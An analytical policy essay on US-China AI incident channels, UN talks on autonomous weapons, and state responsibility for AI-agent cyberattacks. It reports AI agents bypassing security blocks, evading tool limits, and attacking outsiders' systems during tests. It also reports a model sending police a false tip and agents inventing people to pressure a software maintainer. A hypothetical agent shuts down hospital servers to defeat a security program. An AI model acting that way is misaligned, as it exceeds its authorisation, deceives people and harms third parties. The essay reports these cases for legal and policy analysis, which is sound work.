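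The two governments published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". Each text has one sentence on the channel, and neither defines its term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

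According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text does not use it. The difference could matter because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid a report could argue that a chatbot's mistake about a cargo ship doesn't qualify. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence there without discussing a specific definition. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

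*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described the channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious incidents". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear how far the channel exists in practice. 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for Chinese state television, quotes Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, an American think tank, who understood that it was already operating. A week earlier, 虎嗅网 had described it as still a concept.

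According to the same commentary, the main open question is who decides what counts as a "serious national security threat". China wants reciprocity and does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. The dispute over self-defence raised the same question, but less depends on the answer here because an alert does not give any state a right to retaliate. Each government could therefore start with its own threshold and publish some examples of what it would report. Reporting more than the other side expected would waste some time.

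The cargo ship case might also fall under another arrangement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If they don't decide which channel handles a military AI error, each might expect the warning to arrive through a different channel.

### A standing dialogue or an exchange of technical practice

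In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body to settle such questions. It would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and hold consultations after an incident. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world, presumably including the boarding of a ship.

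Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings about safety at sea, with working groups and special meetings when needed, but unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, it does not list forbidden manoeuvres. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. Officers from both countries met under the agreement that September to discuss how to avoid another collision.

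Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The maritime talks have survived for decades, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A dialogue that either side can suspend in protest may be unavailable in a crisis. The alert channel should therefore be separate from the meetings, with its own staff and regular tests like those of the UN's contact directory, so that it stays open when meetings are cancelled.

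Others would limit the talks to exchanging technical practice. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Engineers can do this without agreeing on what an incident is or admitting that they have had one. A narrow exchange might also avoid some of the mismatch in the earlier talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how China treated those talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

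But even with better testing before release, an officer would still need to know whom to call about a cargo ship. Technical exchange has risks too, because a test for dangerous abilities can reveal what a country's models can do. Kratsios's objection is also weak against a body that gives neither government authority over the other.

A stronger objection to the proposal is that it begins with shared definitions. Gomez and colleagues would support that order, since they argue that reporting triggers cannot work until people agree on categories of harm and have the data to measure them. Their argument is convincing for psychological harm, but countries report smallpox to the WHO without first agreeing on a general definition of a serious outbreak. If the United States and China postponed alerts until they had a complete taxonomy, they might wait as long as the UN has waited for a definition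 of force in cyberspace. They could instead start by reporting a few named events, compare testing methods at the same time, and leave general definitions for later.

### What laboratories would have to reveal

A government may refuse to report an incident because the report would show how advanced its laboratories are or how badly they guard their models. This worry is reasonable. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defend US-China AI talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because this argument is public, it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

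A state can send a useful alert without revealing most of its secrets. In the port example, China would need to know when the agent entered the network, what it was doing and how to block it, but not the model's weights, training methods or test results. As with a nuclear accident, the reporting state could send such an alert without admitting fault.

Incidents that cross a border may not stay secret. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data bypassed a security block and entered a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where it obtained internal files. According to 陈, OpenAI noticed this only in August, told Australia on 10 September and apologised publicly on 28 September. The company had missed the chance to warn Australia early and still had to explain itself in public. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's systems, China might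 have spent those three months investigating what looked like an American operation.

The case also shows why a state that has to report incidents to another state needs to require its own developers to report them to it. Developers usually see a danger first, but Gomez and colleagues observe that developers also have the least incentive to report it. California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion, because it injured nobody, so if a similar intrusion had happened in China, American officials might have learned of it from the Chinese.

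The objection is harder to answer when the other state has noticed nothing. The United States had little reason to tell China about the cargo ship once the aircraft had turned back, and a duty to report would probably not have changed that. The duty might have mattered if Chinese forces had seen the aircraft and begun to respond, because quickly admitting the error would then have protected American crews too. Drafters could require a report once forces have begun to act on an AI error, but governments would probably comply mainly when the other side might find out.

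States will be most reluctant to report a stolen model. If American officials suspected Chinese intelligence, alerting Beijing would reveal to the thieves that the developer had discovered them. If a criminal group had stolen the model, both governments would have reason to cooperate, since the group could use it against hospitals in either country. States would more readily accept a duty to report only thefts by groups that neither government controls, although officials may not know in the first days who the thieves are.

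## What have states tried to define as an autonomous attack?

States have agreed on how to describe an autonomous weapon, but not on which of these weapons to forbid. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and individual protocols on weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), separate from the cyber groups of the same name, first met in 2017. Delegations' proposals have since ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

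States in the weapons talks disagree mainly about how large a role a human must play, rather than how much harm an operation must do, which was the dispute in the cyber talks. A drone that picks out a single soldier by itself raises the question of the human's role, while a missile that a pilot aims at a barracks does not, even if it kills a hundred soldiers.

### The working description, word by word

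In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, the experts provisionally agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). It combines one or more weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The draft names no existing weapons, so the answers in the table are inferences from its wording.

| System | How it works | Does the description cover it? |
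|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | A person marks the target and the bomb steers towards the laser spot | No, because a person selects the target |
| Drone that locks on | A pilot picks a vehicle and software steers the last stretch, even if the enemy jams the radio link | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Surveillance drone | Software recognises vehicles, but the drone carries no weapon | No, because it cannot engage |
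| Lavender, used by Israel in Gaza | Software recommends people as targets, officers approve them and aircraft strike | No, if an officer approves each target |
| Pressure-activated land mine | It explodes under anything heavy enough | Doubtful, because it hardly identifies or selects |
| Phalanx, a naval gun | In automatic mode it finds and shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Yes, if the power to stop it is not an "intervention" |
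| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition | It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into the source | Yes |

The word "select" has caused some of the most detailed argument. Under the December draft, a weapon can still fit the description when a person has set the parameters of its target. The Harpy therefore still selects its target when its instruction is to attack any radar on certain frequencies. On the last day of the group's work in September 2026, its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, drew a further distinction, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A weapon apparently falls outside the description if military staff choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation, but stays inside it if they choose only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to hit. This distinction is hard to apply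 when the formation moves, since a weapon sent after one armoured column must still decide whether each vehicle it meets belongs to that column.

The word "lethal" excludes far fewer weapons than it seems to. The experts agreed that a weapon still counts if someone can use it merely to injure people or damage objects, so the Harpy counts even if nobody is near the radar.

"Without intervention" is the vaguest part. If a sailor's power to stop the Phalanx counted as an intervention, almost any supervised weapon would fall outside the description. A system does fall outside it if a person approves every strike, however little thought she gives to each one, so an army could avoid the description by adding a cursory approval step. One Israeli source told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender recommended.

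The description also depends on what a system can do, not on how its crew uses it. In den Bosch said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole September version and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A Phalanx therefore counts even while its crew keeps it in manual mode. The history of land mines suggests this was a sensible choice. A 1996 CCW protocol defined anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" to explode near a person, which let governments argue that a mine had some other main purpose. The states that negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty dropped the word "primarily".

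A definition based on what a weapon can do covers defensive guns that navies have used since about 1980, which few governments would ban. Supporters of new rules therefore favour what Switzerland calls a two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

### Prohibitions that mostly repeat existing law

Most of the prohibitions in the December draft would add little to international humanitarian law. They would bar states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with that law, and from aiming them at civilians. The law already forbids doing any of this with other weapons, such as rifles or bombs.

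One more specific prohibition forbids states to use an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", but adds "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). A government that thinks IHL requires little anticipation can therefore conclude that the ban also requires little.

The draft's measures on human control go further, though most are worded only as what states "should" do. States should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. They should also be able to switch the weapon off in time or build it to disable itself. The draft contains no figures for these limits, so one hour over a square kilometre of desert and one month over a busy sea would both count.

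The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to "significantly" change its own mission without human intervention. In September the chair adopted "material" throughout the text because he found words such as "substantially" too ambiguous, but lawyers can dispute what is "material" just as easily.

### Fifty drones over an empty town

Suppose an army releases fifty drones over a town whose residents have left. For six hours the drones will attack anyone carrying a rifle, then land. Enemy jamming prevents anyone from recalling them earlier. Governments and campaigners have proposed several tests that would classify this attack differently.

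Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase. The phrase usually means that a person must know how the weapon will behave and what surrounds the target, and must be able to intervene in time. The drones would probably fail this test, because nobody could call off the attack if a family returned to the town or a soldier tried to surrender with his rifle still on his shoulder. But no treaty specifies how much control is meaningful, and a commander might argue that limiting the drones to six hours in an empty town is enough.

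The US Defense Department has used a different phrase since 2012, when its directive on autonomy in weapons began requiring systems that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can come before the launch, so the attack could meet this standard if the commander had tested the drones and had good evidence that the town was empty. The standard suits weapons like the Phalanx, because a sailor has no time to assess each missile. Its weakness is that the state using the weapon decides what is appropriate.

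The experts' draft combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations were already debating what this meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By September 2026, the chair, Türkiye and the United States were all using the phrase "control and human judgment". In this wording, "human" may apply only to the judgment, so a government could argue that software may supply the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reads the same report as requiring human control.

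The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would avoid measuring control in this case. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would apply to the fifty drones no matter how empty the town was.

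The ICRC argues that a weapon can hardly recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier in realistic combat, and that police forces, armed groups or criminals might also acquire such weapons. A government could object that the army might shell the town instead, which would be lawful and might do more damage. That objection has some merit if the town is empty, but the army would have to be right about that for six hours.

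The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if they are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying ordinary passengers by the time a weapon hits it. A tank does not change status in this way. Under this rule, a Harpy could still attack military radars and a Phalanx could still shoot down missiles.

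The ICRC also wants to ban weapons that behave unpredictably. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has likewise called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Predictability is harder to check than a target profile. Testers can measure how often a drone misidentifies a rifle on a training ground, but states would still have to agree on an acceptable error rate and on how closely the training ground must resemble a battlefield.

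China's test is by far the narrowest. In papers it submitted in 2018 and 2022, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal
- no human controls it at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

A weapon must presumably have all five features to be banned, since lethality alone would cover every rifle. The fifty drones would then be acceptable, because they attack only armed people and do not learn. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and existing law already forbids a weapon that kills regardless of its target. The ban would therefore restrict China very little. It resembles the limits that capable states accept in cyberspace, which prohibit only acts much more serious than what their own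 forces do every day.

### The expert report of September 2026

The United Nations (2025) records that the GGE's mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group finished on the last night of its mandate. The chair stopped the clock, so the report is dated 4 September, although delegates adopted it early the next morning.

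The chair had made some cuts before that night. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September he explained a revised draft, from which he had removed a rule against making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the draft.

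Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States had the references to design, development and ethics removed as well. The final report covers only humanitarian law, where the draft had covered all international law, and it omits the draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some of these terms had been removed from the draft once before, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes complaints about this at consultations in January. The chair had restored them by the summer. He acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

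NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours on the text behind closed doors and removed a requirement that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike. That rule would have covered systems like Lavender, which fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon. It would also have affected current practice, since the *Post* reported that American forces had used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

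Much of this account comes from campaigners and unnamed sources, but Austria supported its main point the following week. It told a preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental.

The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also contains the American and Russian reasons. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new "preventive" restrictions, because humanitarian law already applies in full. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It accepted that humans must control them, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of control.

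The United States did not reject an instrument outright. It praised the description as flexible and clear, but said the group had run out of time to agree on how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified weapon. Both are real technical questions, and France also listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. But lack of time does not explain why it would want to delete safeguards that most other states had already accepted.

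### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee called for negotiations to begin, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but China did not (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had just proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028.

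The CCW's Review Conference took up his proposal in Geneva from 16 November. The most detailed account of the talks is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and some of his evidence comes from hallway conversations about closed meetings. By his account, supporters of a treaty gave up one term after another during the final night. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first had been replaced with "elaborate" and the second had been deleted.

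Independent reports support the outcome, but not every step that led to it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

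The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated a binding treaty. The parties to the CCW have also moved from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more. The cybercrime committee had to produce a convention, whereas the GGE may produce voluntary guidelines. Without that phrase, a text that merely described good practice would also fulfil the mandate.

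### What Trump and Xi left open

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military decisions using AI should involve humans, according to a Reuters story published by Military Times. At the time, the word "negotiate" was being removed from the text under discussion in Geneva.

"Involve" is weaker than "control" or "judgment". A person who launches a Harpy is involved in the attack, and so is an officer who approves a software-generated target in 20 seconds. People were also involved throughout when American forces nearly boarded the Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's false report. In that case, it mattered more that a senior analyst had the time and authority to question the report.

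If, as reported, the understanding covers only major military action, the two governments also need to define "major". A nuclear strike or an invasion would qualify. Boarding one cargo ship might not, although it could have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers. A single drone strike probably would not either, but a thousand in a day might. They would then need a rule for adding up small attacks, like the one the Tallinn experts suggested for cyber operations.

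President Biden and President Xi had made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement concerns one decision about one kind of weapon, so nobody has to decide whether the action is major. "Control" also requires more than involvement, since the human must make the decision. The statement does not cover the information a president would rely on, so an AI system could still raise a false alarm about incoming missiles. It is not a binding treaty, and neither government can inspect the other's command system. It is still a much better definition than the 2026 understanding, though it covers a far less likely event.

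### Is this the cyber deadlock again?

The clearest cause the two deadlocks share is that states with advanced forces want to avoid limiting their own choices. The United States and Russia both develop autonomous weapons. They opposed rules that would have applied to weapons and software already in use, but accepted a description that restricts nothing. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text is only descriptive, and it opposes using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

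Russia's legal arguments fit the same pattern. In the cyber talks it says that existing law has gaps and that states need a new treaty, but on autonomous weapons it says that existing law is enough. Russia could fairly reply that humanitarian law has governed weapons for more than a century and computer networks only recently. But it also resisted applying humanitarian law to cyberspace in 2017, so its preference seems to depend on which rules would restrain it.

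The other causes of the cyber deadlock mostly do not apply to autonomous weapons. A ban on a weapon gives no state a new right to use force, so fear of retaliation explains little. States also do not disagree here about whether to ban harmful information. Technical attribution is easier because wreckage often shows who built a drone. But the wreckage may not show whether a person approved the strike, and two physically identical drones could differ only in their software. Neither Russia nor the United States relied on this problem in September, but it would make any rule on human control difficult to verify.

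The consensus rule explains more here than in the cyber talks. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. But this majority is less united than the October vote suggests. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which a government could support whether it wanted a ban or voluntary guidance. India voiced concern about stigmatising new technology and asked for more deliberation, and France said it could accept something less than a mandate to negotiate.

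The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks achieved less than they wanted. The new treaty could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Members may also leave if they feel threatened by a state that never joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

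## Who is responsible when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack?

A state is generally responsible for a cyberattack by an AI agent if the people who ran the agent worked for that state or acted on its orders. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. International law doesn't treat the agent as a person, so lawyers look at who deployed it, and it hardly matters how much of the work the agent did. The agent's independence matters more when lawyers ask whether the attack broke a rule, because some rules require intent and an agent may do harm that nobody intended.

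### From an operator to a state

Once investigators know who carried out an operation, legal attribution means deciding whether it counts in law as the act of a state. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lead to roughly these questions:

1. Was the operator an organ of the state, such as a ministry, an army unit or an intelligence service? If so, its official acts are the state's acts.
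2. If not, did the state's law empower the operator to exercise public authority, as it might empower a private company to guard prisoners? Acts in that role count too.
3. If not, did a private operator act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control?
4. If not, did the state later acknowledge the act and adopt it as its own?

If every answer is no, the act is private, although the state may still be responsible for failing to prevent it.

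Lawyers have argued most about what counts as control. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999 a UN war crimes tribunal applied a looser test that required only "overall control" of an organised group, but the Court kept its own test in 2007. Under the Court's test, a government that pays hackers and gives them an AI model is not automatically responsible for each of their intrusions, though the support may itself be unlawful.

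The occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which began in 1979, is the best-known example of adoption. The International Court of Justice did not treat the students' initial seizure of the embassy as an act of Iran, although Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

A state is responsible for its officials' acts in their official capacity even when they disobey orders. Under the United Nations text of Article 7, an organ's act in that capacity is treated as the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". In the Caire case of 1929, an arbitral commission held Mexico responsible after two officers demanded money from a French citizen and then shot him. The officers had no orders to do so, but they used their rank and the means it gave them.

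The rule is less strict for private groups. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives a private group lawful instructions does not assume the risk that the group will carry them out unlawfully. But a state that had effective control of the group remains responsible even if the group ignored particular instructions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code software to break into networks in several countries. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did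 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the final choice of which data to take.

The AI's large share of the work does not change who is legally responsible. The operators chose the targets and used Claude to attack them, so China's responsibility depends on the operators' relationship with the Chinese government.

Calling the group "state-sponsored" does not settle whether China is responsible, because the term is not one of the Commission's categories. Anthropic did not publish its evidence for the link to China or say what the sponsorship consisted of. If the operators were Chinese intelligence officers, or private contractors whom an official had told to attack these organisations, their acts were China's acts. If they chose the victims themselves and later sold the files to a ministry, China would probably not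 be responsible for the intrusions, since buying stolen files is not clearly the same as adopting the theft. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer use, which suggests a large organisation but not necessarily a government.

Even with firm proof that China was responsible, the victims' governments would need to show that China had broken a rule of international law. The Tallinn experts and the African Union disagree about whether spying breaks one. A government that accepts the experts' view that spying is not in itself a violation could prove China was responsible and still have no right to take countermeasures.

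### Claude on government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes acts that no human had ordered. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic described the effects as minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, a model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

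Suppose the police department had been in Canada. Anthropic is a private company and ran these tests for its own purposes, not on the US government's orders, so the false tip would be a private act. If an American agency had sent the tip, Canada could have argued that the United States violated its sovereignty by interfering with policing, which is a function of government. Canada could not make that claim against a company, because only a state can violate another state's sovereignty.

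Canada could still ask Anthropic for compensation or ask the American government to act. Canadian prosecutors could investigate, but cybercrime offences usually require intent, and nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to send the tip. Canada could not suspend a treaty obligation towards the United States unless the United States had broken a duty of its own.

OpenAI is a private company, so its agent's intrusion into the Australian health portal in June 2026 was not an act of the United States unless the government directed it or later adopted it. The government might have adopted it if, for example, officials had learned of the access and told the company to maintain it for the government's use.

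The result would be different if an American agency had been running the model when it made the same mistake. An agreement that forbids only acts of states would therefore cover the agency's mistake but not the company's, even though the foreign government would suffer the same harm.

### A military agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose a military cyber unit orders an AI agent to copy files from a foreign defence ministry without damaging anything. The ministry shares a data centre with a public hospital. A security program blocks the agent, so the agent shuts down the servers that run the program, and the hospital loses access to its patient records. Two patients die before engineers restore access.

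The unit is an organ of the state, so the state cannot avoid attribution by showing that the agent had orders not to damage anything. Lawyers could reach this result by treating the agent as equipment, so that the state's act is launching it and the shutdown is a consequence. They could also compare the agent to a soldier who disobeys orders. They would then have to apply Article 7 by analogy, because it covers organs, persons and entities and was not written with software in mind.

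The choice makes more difference if a private contractor runs the agent. The government might then be able to rely on its order to damage nothing, because a state does not generally assume the risk that a contractor will exceed its instructions. That defence is weaker if the order to break into the ministry was itself unlawful, or if the government closely controlled the contractor. Drafters could remove the doubt by making a state responsible for any agent that it deploys or that others deploy on its behalf, whether or not the agent follows the state's orders.

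A British case from July 2026 resembles this example, although it involved no military operation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

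Nobody at AISI had told the agents to deceive anyone. But AISI is a government body and was running them as part of its official work, so if they had damaged a foreign ministry's network, Britain would have found it hard to deny that the act was its own. It could still have argued that the act was lawful, because it does not accept a separate rule on sovereignty, though France would probably have disagreed.

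A government might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. The Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather diverting a state aircraft into foreign territory. The excuse fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government whose unit releases an agent without limiting which systems it can reach will have trouble making this plea, particularly since AISI has published what can happen.

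### Which rules require intent?

The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, so the answer depends on the rule that the victim says the state has broken.

| Rule | Does it require intent? | Does the shutdown at the hospital break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty | Generally not, for states that accept the rule | Probably, because a public service failed |
| Non-intervention | In effect yes, because coercion implies a purpose | No, because nobody was trying to force a government's hand |
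| Ban on the use of force | Disputed, but Australia counts only intended or reasonably expected consequences | On Australia's test, only if the unit should have expected such harm |
| Armed attack, which permits self-defence | Disputed, but most of the Tallinn experts said no | Possibly, if two deaths are grave enough |
| Voluntary UN norm on critical infrastructure | Yes for damage, less clearly for impairing a public service | Arguable |
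| Cybercrime treaties | Yes, on the part of an individual | Probably not, though the planned copying could be an offence |

The International Court of Justice has given some support to the view that an armed attack requires intent. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, it rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran, partly because nobody had shown that a mine was laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. Lawyers disagree about whether the Court meant this as a general requirement. If it did, a state attacked by a runaway agent could not respond in self-defence, however many people died, until it had evidence that someone in the other government intended the harm.

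When a rule does require intent, it means human intent, and no established rule treats a model's reasoning as the intention of the state that runs it. But developers can record that reasoning, and the records can closely resemble evidence of a state of mind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the real internet. In one incident, according to SecurityWeek, 87 percent of the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise, and only 1 percent raised the possibility that they belonged to an outsider. In another experiment, when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer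 that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

If a human hacker had left these records, the first would suggest an honest mistake and the second recklessness. For a state, they are more useful as evidence of what its officials should have expected. A military unit whose agent had already attacked outsiders in tests could hardly claim to be surprised when the agent did so again. An unplanned act can therefore meet a test based on reasonable expectation, such as Australia's, but not easily one that requires intentional damage.

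This gives governments a reason to prefer vague orders. An officer who tells an agent to "get the files" can deny any intention to shut down a hospital more easily than one who lists permitted actions. Drafters could forbid states to deploy an agent against foreign networks without fixed limits on its targets and actions. The prohibited act would then be the deployment, which the officer intends, so nobody would have to ask whether anyone intended the later harm.

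Intent can also form after the event. If the commander learns that the agent has accidentally taken control of the hospital's servers and leaves it there, the commander has decided to let the intrusion continue.

### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

If a private company or a criminal runs the agent, the victim may still have a claim against the state the agent operates from. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop activity on its territory that it knows is harming another state's rights, though it does not have to succeed. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice applied this principle to mines in Albanian waters.

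The status of due diligence in cyberspace is disputed. Gronke and Steinbrecher find "certain expectations regarding due diligence" as early as the 2013 UN report, but some governments still regard it only as a voluntary norm. The Tallinn experts treated it as binding for operations with "serious adverse consequences" for another state, so the problem of agreeing on a threshold remains. They did not read it as a general duty to monitor networks in advance.

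The espionage campaign shows that a single attack could involve several governments. The hackers may have been in one country, the company that ran the model was in another, and the hackers could have rented servers in a third. The duty is clearest for a country that hosts a server. If a victim sends that country's government the server's address and evidence of a continuing attack, the government can order the hosting company to disconnect the server. The company may not have known until then what its customer was doing.

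A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see users' requests and block their accounts. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By the time the American government knew about the campaign, there was probably little left for it to stop. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot block anyone who has downloaded them. Useful precautions for such models would have to come before release, and the existing duty probably doesn't require a government to impose them.

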